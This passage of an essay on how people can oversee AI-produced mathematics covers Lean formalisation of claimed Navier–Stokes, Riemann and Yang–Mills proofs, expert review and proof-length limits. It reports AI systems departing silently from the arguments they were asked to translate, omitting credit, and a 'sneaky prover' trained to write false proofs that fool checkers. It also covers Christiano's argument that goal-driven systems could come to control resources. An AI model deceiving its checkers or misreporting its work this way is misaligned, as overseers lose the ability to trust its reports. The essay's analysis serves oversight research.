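The result hasn't won the prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that on 11 September the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

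In a long paper released on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster claim a blow-up without any outside force. If the paper is correct, it will settle the version of the problem most experts had in mind, but nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times reported on it.

### A correct theorem with an unchecked proof

OpenAI published two versions of its argument, one written for people and one in Lean. It would be natural to assume that checking the second also checks the first. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that it doesn't, and they begin with a school-level example. The theorem says that

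x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The inequality x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 holds for all x ≥ −1, because the left side equals (x − 1)²(x + 1) and neither factor is negative. A deliberately false proof of this inequality squares the wrong factor. It claims that the left side equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of the correct value, 1. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to turn this argument into Lean code that compiles, it corrected the factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

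The usual procedure doesn't prevent the Lean proof from differing from the written one. A model revises its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. The procedure rewards proving the theorem rather than following the written argument, so if that argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma deals with an equation that has a known smooth function F and an unknown solution, written N⁻¹F. It limits how sharply the solution can vary. If ‖G‖ₘ stands for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order m ever reaches, the two versions are:

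- in the written proof, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- in Lean, ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs information about one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves of different frequencies. In the written proof, the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrinks like 1/k³. The function is defined on a two-dimensional surface, where the number of waves near frequency k grows in proportion to k, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, which makes the contributions shrink like 1/k⁴.

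The extra derivative should not affect the main theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. But this Lean code does not verify the four-derivative version, which a mathematician might want to use elsewhere.

They found a larger difference in the part that rules out a second flow with the same start and the same force, where the two versions prove different estimates by different methods.

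Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. But they think the written argument needs the same peer review as any other. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't remove the need for review, since someone would have to check the translation.

Their distinction seems right, and its importance depends on what the overseer wants. An overseer doesn't need the written proof to find out whether a conjecture is true. Anyone who wants to learn from the argument or reuse one of its lemmas needs the written proof, or at least a Lean version of that lemma.

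### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

They consider translating whole texts, where every definition has to keep its meaning. In a version of their example with Goldbach's conjecture, a textbook defines g as the smallest even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and remarks that (g + 1)² = g² + 2g + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark presupposes that g exists, and nobody knows whether it does.

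A model could still translate it into Lean. Lean's usual command for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, g would therefore be 0 in the Lean version, and Lean would confirm that 1² = 1. Lean would accept the algebra whether or not the conjecture is true, so its acceptance would not show whether the textbook's definition made sense.

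The theorem replaces Goldbach's conjecture with an infinite list of polynomial equations. For each equation, the question is whether it has no solution in natural numbers for some number n. Mathematicians know how to turn any program into an equation in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. The question is therefore equivalent to whether the program runs for ever on at least one input.

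Suppose a translator had a device that could solve the halting problem. The translator could use it to check input 0, then 1, then 2, and would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. If the program stops on every input, the search would never end. The theorem shows that no method works for every equation on the list, even with the device. More complicated definitions make the problem harder, without limit.

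The theorem has little bearing on whether an overseer can check a particular formal statement. It rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is right about every text in an infinite family. Someone can still be right about one text, just as programmers can show that a particular program stops even though the halting problem is undecidable. One of the paper's own examples is the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. A one-line proof shows that it has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0.

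A single case, such as g, can still be very hard, but the translator can put "if g exists" before the remark or admit to not knowing. Goldbach's conjecture doesn't need that precaution, because "even", "prime" and "sum" are defined for every natural number. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt a careful expert's reading of the two lines of Lean.

Experience with real translations is more worrying. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked items. Bastounis and colleagues recount that members of the Lean community soon found serious errors. Meta reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a reader who went through them said that none was accurate. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. An overseer who has another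 model read the statement could easily miss similar errors.

### What formalisation costs

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) describes writing formal proofs as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI systems now do most of that work, but there can still be an enormous amount of it. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, or about 67,000 for each page of the original.

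Epoch AI explains that the main reason was a deep theorem that wasn't yet in Lean's library. The human-readable paper could cite the theorem, but the Lean proof had to derive it from first principles. Once a theorem is in the library, later proofs that need it should be much shorter because they can use it without repeating the work.

Checking a very long proof also takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He writes on Xena that he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

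An overseer who accepts only formal proofs will reject some correct informal ones. In Epoch AI's benchmark, each model had up to $300 and 72 hours per problem and had to submit its answer in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. A model that found a correct argument but used up its budget while formalising it would have scored the same as one that made no progress.

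## What can experts establish about a proof they do not understand?

More than half of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 had no formal proof, so overseers depended on mathematicians to read proofs written for people. Even when a formal proof existed, somebody had to decide whether its statement meant what the announcement claimed. Several groups of mathematicians and physicists did one or both of these jobs in 2026, with mixed success.

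### First Proof

A proof is easiest to review if the reviewer has already proved the same result. First Proof gave its reviewers this advantage. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems that had come up in their own research. The organisers kept the existing proofs encrypted for about a week while AI companies and amateurs looked for proofs of their own.

The organisers also tried the problems on publicly available models. The models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, and something very close to one of those was already in the literature. OpenAI used an unreleased model and asked specialists for feedback before announcing that six attempts had a high chance of being correct. It later gave up one of the six, the attempt at the second problem. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia produced six proofs that most of the experts its developers consulted judged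 correct, though the experts were split on one of them.

So specialists who could read the whole argument in ordinary mathematical prose accepted at least one wrong proof and couldn't agree about another. Even a careful expert who finds the rest of a proof convincing may assume that a missing step works when it doesn't.

### Nine readers for eighteen pages

The review of the unit-distance disproof in May went much better. Erdős had conjectured that, for any ε above zero, n points in a plane have at most n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart once n is large enough. OpenAI's model proved that for some ε this bound fails for arbitrarily large n.

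Nine mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it. Rewriting a proof is a stricter test than reading it, because the writer has to supply every step that a reader might skim. The mathematicians trusted the published theorems that the argument cites, including the deep one that later made the Lean version so long. Nobody has found a mistake in their verdict, and the Lean version supports it.

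In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine, says that they also recognised very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model had not credited. Proof checkers do not test for missing credit. She says this would be "professional malpractice" in a human author who knew those papers. Readers who knew the literature could spot the omission, but they could not tell whether the model had drawn on those papers or come up with the ideas independently.

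### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October release was too large for anyone to review that thoroughly. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's guide to them was about 40 pages long, and the mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

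A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had ruined the main argument of one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding them. On 29 November the number of withdrawals was still three.

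By then about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the manuscripts' online repository. But some of the Lean code proves something other than the manuscript's main theorem. Xena gives the example of manuscript 194, which claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary in the manuscript. Buzzard added that for many of the manuscripts nobody had yet systematically checked whether the Lean statement matched the written one, though he had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

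Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but that 0.4 per cent is not a reliable error rate, because people clearly hadn't read all of them carefully. Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He thought seven of them were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the unformalised majority and expects some manuscripts to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

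Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help reviewers estimate how many of the published proofs are wrong. Suppose the model solved 350 of 4,000 problems and, on 1 per cent of the rest, wrote a false proof that passed the company's checks. OpenAI would then publish about 37 false proofs among 387, or nearly one in ten. If the model had tried only 750 problems and solved the same 350, about 4 of the 354 published proofs would be false, or roughly one in ninety, though the proofs might look equally good in both cases.

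It may also be hard to find reviewers for some of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected the model had proposed its own problems. If so, only a handful of people may be able to judge some of the manuscripts.

In September, nine mathematicians formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them about setting up an advisory board. Members accept no payment for the work and have no say over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. On 29 September the group published recommendations, including that companies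 be more open about the models behind their results.

AGMAI advises on how to release results. It said that the October manuscripts include solutions to hundreds of open questions, but it has not endorsed the proofs. A reader who knew only that OpenAI had consulted nine eminent mathematicians could easily have thought that they had checked the mathematics.

### Five physicists and a million lines of Lean

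Later in October, reviewers faced a single proof longer than most books. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Clay institute's prize problem, someone must prove that the quantum version of the theory exists, meaning that it makes mathematical sense without approximations. They must also prove that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

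On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved existence. The company gave its material, including a 1,147-page natural-language proof and a Lean version of about a million lines, to five physicists: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They kept both versions private while reviewing them.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statement in Lean with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the written one. They left the computer to check the logic. On 10 November they announced that they were satisfied and released the Lean code. They still held back the written proof, which, according to Mint, they "do not claim to fully understand".

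Douglas and colleagues disclosed on 25 November that their review had found the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A construction can satisfy the general rules for a quantum theory and still be a different theory, perhaps one whose particles never interact. The committee devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

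Lean accepted the weaker theorem because its proof was valid. The committee concluded that the hard question in a case like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". People who knew the physics had to answer that question, and they did so without following the 1,147 pages.

The committee's secrecy made it harder for anyone else to check its judgement. AGMAI called for the immediate release of the material. Hindustan Times reports that the physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before they released it. On 25 November they defended a short delay in principle, but said the wider physics community should set such a policy. They then released all the remaining material, including material about other theories, and marked each item as unassessed.

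### What counts as existence?

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that OpenAI has proved only a weak form of existence, which the official problem rules out. To construct such a theory, people replace space and time with a grid of points inside a finite box, where the calculations make sense. Then they make the grid finer and the box larger, and try to prove that the theory's predictions settle on definite values.

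A weaker method, called *compactness*, shows only that the predictions stay within fixed bounds. A general theorem then guarantees that some infinite selection of the approximations settles down. For example, the list

1.1, −1.01, 1.001, −1.0001, …

stays within bounds but never settles. Every other term, starting with the first, gets closer to 1, and the remaining terms get closer to −1. Compactness guarantees at least one limit of this kind. It doesn't show that there is only one, or that the limit has the properties anyone wanted.

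Woit quotes a clause from Jaffe and Witten's official description of the problem. The clause excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms expected of a quantum theory. He says OpenAI's proof is of exactly this sort, and that the company has proved neither a mass gap nor anything comparable. According to Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the paper that accompanies the proof acknowledges that it does not prove a mass gap or show that the limit for an infinitely large box is unique.

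The committee's statement of 25 November does not answer Woit's argument. Its stronger tests could be part of an answer, because the clause allows a compactness argument if the solver also establishes enough about the limit. Jaffe's support also carries some weight, since he helped write the clause. But whether the theory is Yang–Mills theory is a separate question from whether the proof meets the terms of the prize. Woit seems to have the stronger case on the terms of the prize, given what the accompanying paper leaves unproved, though this depends on how much the tests establish.

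Edward Witten, the other author of the official description, called the proof a "very important milestone". He told Mint that it built on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten Balabans could have finished the work by the 1990s. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is still far off. George Ellis, a South African cosmologist, doubts the claim itself. Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist at Wits University in Johannesburg, accepts that models can carry out long technical arguments when somebody has written down exactly what to prove. But he says that this proof brought certainty without clarity, and that for physicists the reasoning is the real result.

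Computation cannot settle the disagreement with Woit, because nobody disputes that the Lean proof is valid. If he is right, five distinguished physicists approved a formal statement that the press then wrongly reported as half of a prize problem. Explaining why he is wrong, if he is, still takes an expert. An overseer with no training in quantum field theory would probably not have noticed either the clause or the weakness in OpenAI's first theorem.

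With Goldbach's conjecture, the same job means reading two lines of Lean. Yang–Mills theory is harder partly because experts haven't agreed on the definitions. Woit had already argued in *Formalization of QFT?* that there is no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. He was discussing a Lean project that used a five-axiom definition from a book by James Glimm and Jaffe. In his view, the definition fits only one simple kind of field and doesn't apply to the fields in Yang–Mills theory.

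Even people who try to write these statements carefully make mistakes. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, includes a history of its corrections. An independent review in September 2026 found that one condition in the Yang–Mills statement was reversed. Contributors had removed a faulty part of the Navier–Stokes material in June, but it reappeared in July and they removed it again in September.

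### Proofs that nobody has surveyed

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases and having a computer check them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had understood a proof to be something a person could survey from beginning to end. Nobody had surveyed this one, so he said that accepting it meant accepting the result of a computer experiment as part of a proof.

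Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius called Simon. Simon proves many important results in the usual way, then later announces others whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. His colleagues begin to write "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form but, unlike an appeal to Simon, was backed by evidence that computers are reliable.

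An overseer who accepted the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof because a brilliant model had written it would be in the position of Simon's colleagues. The committee instead relied on Lean, whose reliability people can test separately from the model's. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

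Without such a check, experts may be unable to certify a proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after several years the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the Kepler conjecture and the four-colour theorem among the results that now have formal proofs.

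The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case than any of these, because Alpöge released no conventional proof. He said a printed version would be far too long for a person to check. Sutherland published a log of the computer checks, and according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a few of them were still running on 22 November.

Reviewers could be more confident about this proof than about Yang–Mills theory, even though they understood less of the argument. They needed to understand the claim, and they could, because mathematicians had long agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis means and Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it.

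### Trusting people who trust a machine

Most people who believe these results haven't checked even the statement. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on experts in this way in an article about a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Hardwig argued that if you have good reason to think someone else has good reasons for a belief, you have good reason to hold it too, even if you never see the evidence and couldn't follow it. He thought that insisting on thinking everything through alone would often be less rational.

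By this standard, a rater who knows no physics can reasonably believe that OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem has a valid proof. The rater trusts the committee and others who have run the code, who in turn have good evidence that Lean's kernel is reliable. In Hardwig's example, someone understood each part of the evidence. Much of the Riemann proof may not yet be understood by anyone, so the reasons for trusting it are mostly reasons for trusting the checkers.

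Hardwig's principle helps the rater much less when experts disagree. The rater can't judge for themselves whether Woit or OpenAI is right about what the prize requires, so they have to rely on indirect clues, such as who has the relevant expertise, who gains from the claim and whether anyone has answered the objection.

Few referees read every line of a long paper with equal care, and many treat clear, professional writing as a sign that the author is competent. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that polished writing no longer signals a sound argument, because AI models can write fluently whether the argument works or not. Suppose that 90 per cent of sound proofs were once well written, compared with 30 per cent of unsound ones. Good writing would then have tripled the odds that a proof was sound. If a model writes equally well in both cases, the quality of its writing doesn't change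 the odds.

Bad writing has also become a less useful warning that a proof is wrong. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the 722 manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Some of those manuscripts may well be correct, so a reviewer who rejected them for bad writing could throw away a correct proof.

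Many mathematicians also want more from a proof than reliable confirmation that a statement is true. In June 2026 a working group published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It recommends how mathematicians, institutions and policymakers should respond to AI. In September, 25 leading mathematicians wrote in an open letter that solving problems is only a proxy for conceptual understanding, according to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

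### Training a model to write for weaker readers

If experts can't follow a model's proofs, developers could train the model to write proofs that they can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in 2024 on school maths problems, with models that are now long out of date. They used a *prover-verifier game*, in which a strong model writes solutions and a much smaller one judges them:

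1. The small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The strong model, the prover, learns to play two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

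The sneaky prover stops the helpful one from winning the verifier's approval with style alone. If the verifier approved anything that looked neat, the sneaky prover would exploit this, and the verifier would learn to look for something harder to fake.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to judge, although people took no part in the training and had less than a minute per solution. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them.

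The model trained to be both correct and easy to check gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this shortfall the *legibility tax*. It probably arises because the prover loses reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't check, so training pushes it away from methods that work but are hard to explain. Those might be the only methods that work on a problem like Yang–Mills existence.

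In 2026 Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed dividing the work between two models to lessen this problem. They first train a solver purely for accuracy and leave it unchanged. They then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a weaker checker can follow, while keeping the same answer. The solver can therefore use a good method even if it is hard to explain.

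The translation may not show how the solver reached its answer, just as OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result differs from the written proof. This matters most if the overseer wants to know why the solver believes something it has no proof of.

Legible writing can also make a bad proof more dangerous. As training went on, people got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. A company wouldn't deliberately release that version, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to write false proofs that convince both the verifier and people. The helpful prover didn't learn to do this because its reward depended on matching the known answers as well as convincing the verifier.

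School maths problems come with an answer key, but for research proofs experts would have to create one by grading many arguments, and the legibility of the result would depend on how well they graded. Only a few people can grade arguments in a subject like Yang–Mills theory, and as of 25 November 2026 the committee had not yet assessed the rest of the material OpenAI had given it.

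## Which truths could no overseer reach, even with help?

The physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof could have worked through all 1,147 pages given enough years, and better tools or more training would have made that easier. Some truths might stay out of reach however good the tools became. But if the model can't establish those truths either, it has no knowledge of them for better oversight to uncover. So for each kind of limit, it matters whether the model is better able to establish the truth than its overseer is.

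### Truths that the axioms leave open

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and inference rules that a machine could apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that for any consistent system with enough arithmetic, there is a statement about numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

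Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns one formal system at a time, so it doesn't show that some truths have no proof at all. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls that common reading a misunderstanding. Anyone can "prove" an undecided statement in another system by adding it as an axiom. Still, some truths about numbers can't be proved even in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are more than enough for ordinary mathematics.

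Goodstein's theorem is a natural example of a truth that a weaker system can't prove. To build a Goodstein sequence, you write a number in powers of 2, replace every 2 with a 3 (including any in the exponents), and subtract 1. You then write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. The sequence that starts at 4, or 2², continues with 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, 60 and 83. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. For the one that starts at 4, the number of steps has more than 121 million digits, so nobody could confirm the result by calculating. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can't prove Goodstein's theorem. An overseer who relied only on those axioms couldn't accept a result that mathematicians have good reason to believe.

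Goldbach's conjecture might be undecided in ZFC. But if it is false, some even number is an exception, and a long enough calculation would prove that in ZFC and in much weaker systems. So if ZFC can't disprove the conjecture, the conjecture is true. A proof that it is undecided would therefore also show that it is true, but that proof would need some assumption beyond ZFC.

A model that relied only on proofs from ZFC would then be no better placed than its overseer. It might do better if it had good reason to accept a stronger axiom. For decades, for example, set theorists asked whether every set of a certain fairly simple kind has a well-defined size, a question ZFC turned out not to decide. They found a proof only by assuming that some extremely large infinite sets exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many set theorists find such axioms plausible, though the axioms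 remain more controversial than ZFC.

Suppose a model offered a short Lean proof of Goldbach's conjecture from an axiom of this kind. Lean would list the axiom, so the overseer would at least know about it. The overseer would only have to decide whether the axiom and ZFC are consistent together, not whether the enormous sets really exist. If they are consistent, the conjecture must be true, because a counterexample would let the same system disprove the conjecture as well as prove it.

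But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency. ZFC can't prove a stronger system consistent either, so the overseer would need other evidence, such as decades of use without a contradiction. If the model had better evidence but couldn't convey it, that would be an oversight gap.

The continuum hypothesis states that no infinite collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the points on a line. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) neither prove nor disprove it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication whether it is true, false or neither. If a model gave it 97 per cent credence, the overseer should first ask what would count as being right.

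Gödel's theorem doesn't give people an advantage over models. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose have argued that it gives people an advantage over machines, because a person can see the truth of a statement that a given machine can't prove. The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the machine's system is consistent, and people can't always tell whether it is. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about equations are absolutely unsolvable.

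### Proofs too long to write down

Other statements have proofs too long for anyone ever to write. One example is "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, Peano arithmetic would prove it, but could also disprove it by verifying that the short proof exists. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true.

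The statement also has a proof in Peano arithmetic, which checks that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it. That proof is at least a googolplex symbols long. But with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a short proof.

Gödel claimed in 1936 that something similar happens at every step in a sequence of systems. The first is Peano arithmetic, the next adds sets of numbers, the next adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any rule a computer could follow to turn one length into a larger one, such as squaring it, there is a theorem whose shortest proof in the lower system is longer than the result of applying the rule to the length of its shortest proof in the next system up. Buss (2021) notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel never gave a proof of this. Others proved versions of it, and Buss (1994), in *On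 Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication that measures length in steps, as Gödel did.

A slightly less artificial example is the claim that a system cannot prove a contradiction in fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A result of Pavel Pudlák that Buss describes implies that any proof of this claim within the system would need roughly 10⁹⁵ symbols or more, ignoring constant factors, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

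Debate can't help with a proof that long if the defender must write out the whole argument, but the model can't write it out either. If the model relies on the short proof in the stronger system, the overseer can read that proof too and only has to decide whether to trust the extra axiom. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture has a short proof, one too long to write out, or none.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how long a machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If about n or n² steps were enough, he wrote, a machine could replace a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. One could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further. Buss argues that mathematics is probably too hard for a machine to find proofs that quickly. If he is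 right, finding proofs will stay much harder than checking them.

### Claims that nobody can state in Lean

Most of the questions people want a model to answer are outside mathematics, such as what Alice is thinking, whether a plan will do harm over ten years, or whether a policy is good.

Alice's thoughts may be definite, but nobody can observe them. The effects of the plan will be partly visible in ten years, but people will still disagree about what would have happened without it. People could agree on every consequence of the policy and still disagree about whether it was good, because they value different things.

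An overseer could replace the question about the policy with a precise one, such as whether average incomes will rise by 2 per cent. The overseer could then check the model's answer, but it might be the right answer to a question nobody had meant to ask, like the proof of Goldbach's conjecture that used the wrong definition of a prime.

Christiano introduced inaccessible information because he thought that claims like these could give some AI systems a dangerous advantage. His argument has four premises:

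1. Models will acquire inaccessible knowledge, such as what Alice is thinking, because it helps them predict things that people can check.
2. People can train models only on what is accessible. If they reward answers about Alice's thoughts for being plausible and consistent, a human simulator can do just as well as an honest model.
3. What people care about depends on inaccessible facts, and ignoring those facts is costly. Christiano imagined a company that chose everything by quick, measurable tests. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would use up its customers' goodwill, and it would stop making research progress.
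4. At least one ambitious long-term goal is accessible, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A system trained to pursue that goal can use everything it knows, including what it can't or won't tell anyone.

If all four hold, systems with measurable goals could outcompete systems meant to serve people, and could end up controlling most resources. Christiano stressed that people need one particular quantity to be accessible to get what they want, whereas the danger arises if *any* suitable goal is accessible.

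The first premise seems the safest. The second depends on how well honesty transfers from checkable questions, and nobody can yet measure that transfer where it matters most. The fourth is the most speculative, because somebody would have to build such a system, on purpose or by accident, and Christiano left that for another discussion.

Mathematics has a mild version of the third premise. The number of conjectures settled is easier to measure than understanding, so a company that rewarded its models only for that number could produce many theorems that nobody understands.

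One suggestion is to reward a system for increasing people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so that nobody has to specify the right one. Christiano agreed that a way to measure this would be progress. But this ability depends on what people *could* do in situations that never arise, so it is also hard to check. The measure would also leave out things that matter, such as whether people can still think clearly about what they want.

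### Flint's reply

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines people who have machine learning but have not discovered Newton's laws. They train a network to predict where the planets will appear in the sky, and it becomes very accurate. It has presumably learned something like the law of gravity, but nobody can read that law from its millions of internal numbers. If they also train it to explain its predictions, they have no correct explanation to compare its answer with, so they can reward only short explanations that sound right to them.

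Flint takes this as a strong argument against the usual way of building AI, in which developers search for a model that scores well on a test. He argues that people have to look inside a model and understand how it works to find out whether it is honest. He points out that engineers make aeroplanes, toothbrushes and microwave ovens mostly by design rather than by blind search.

Christiano answered that in AI, search has so far worked much better than design, and there are no competitive designs to copy. He was more hopeful about the future, when AI systems might do the designing. Another commenter objected that even a fully understood learning program becomes less transparent once it has learned something. Flint accepted that a well-designed system would probably still search for its own explanations and plans. That is a serious concession, because an overseer who understood every line of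 the learning program might still not know what it had concluded about Goldbach's conjecture.

### When the world can check the answer

People discovered Newton's laws with no one to grade their work. Some researchers therefore suggest that training should copy science, which has repeatedly reached truths that nobody knew in advance. Science did this partly because some ideas work when people try them and others don't. Developers could reward models for predictions that come true and inventions that work.

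Slow tests can still be useful. Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to predict that a comet would return in 1758, and it appeared that December, nearly 17 years after his death. Astronomers could trust the laws before then because they were simple enough to write down and test on other things. Christiano wasn't very worried about scientific hypotheses, since they are usually simple. He worried more about judgements that resemble intuition, where the only defence may be that similar judgements have turned out well before.

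For those, slow outcomes are a problem. A model that recommended a plan in 2026 would get its first full result in 2036, long after newer models had replaced it. A market could give the model some of its reward early if its argument moved other people's forecasts in a direction that later proved right. But those forecasts can only predict what the judges will decide in 2036. If the judges won't be able to tell whether the plan did harm, the market will reward predicting their opinion.

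Rare outcomes take too many trials to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a type of plan leads to disaster less than once in 10,000 times, an overseer would need about 30,000 trials without a disaster. If a mistake would be irreversible, the overseer can't safely wait to see whether it happens. A prediction market on human extinction, for example, could never pay the people who bet that it would happen.

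Even when tests are fast and safe, rewarding results gives a model a reason to find things out, but not to explain them. Companies often keep profitable discoveries secret, and a model rewarded only for results would gain nothing by sharing what it had learned.

### Choosing between experts who are copies

If an overseer can't check a claim or wait for the outcome, they may still be able to judge the source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence, most of which become weaker when the experts are copies of one model:

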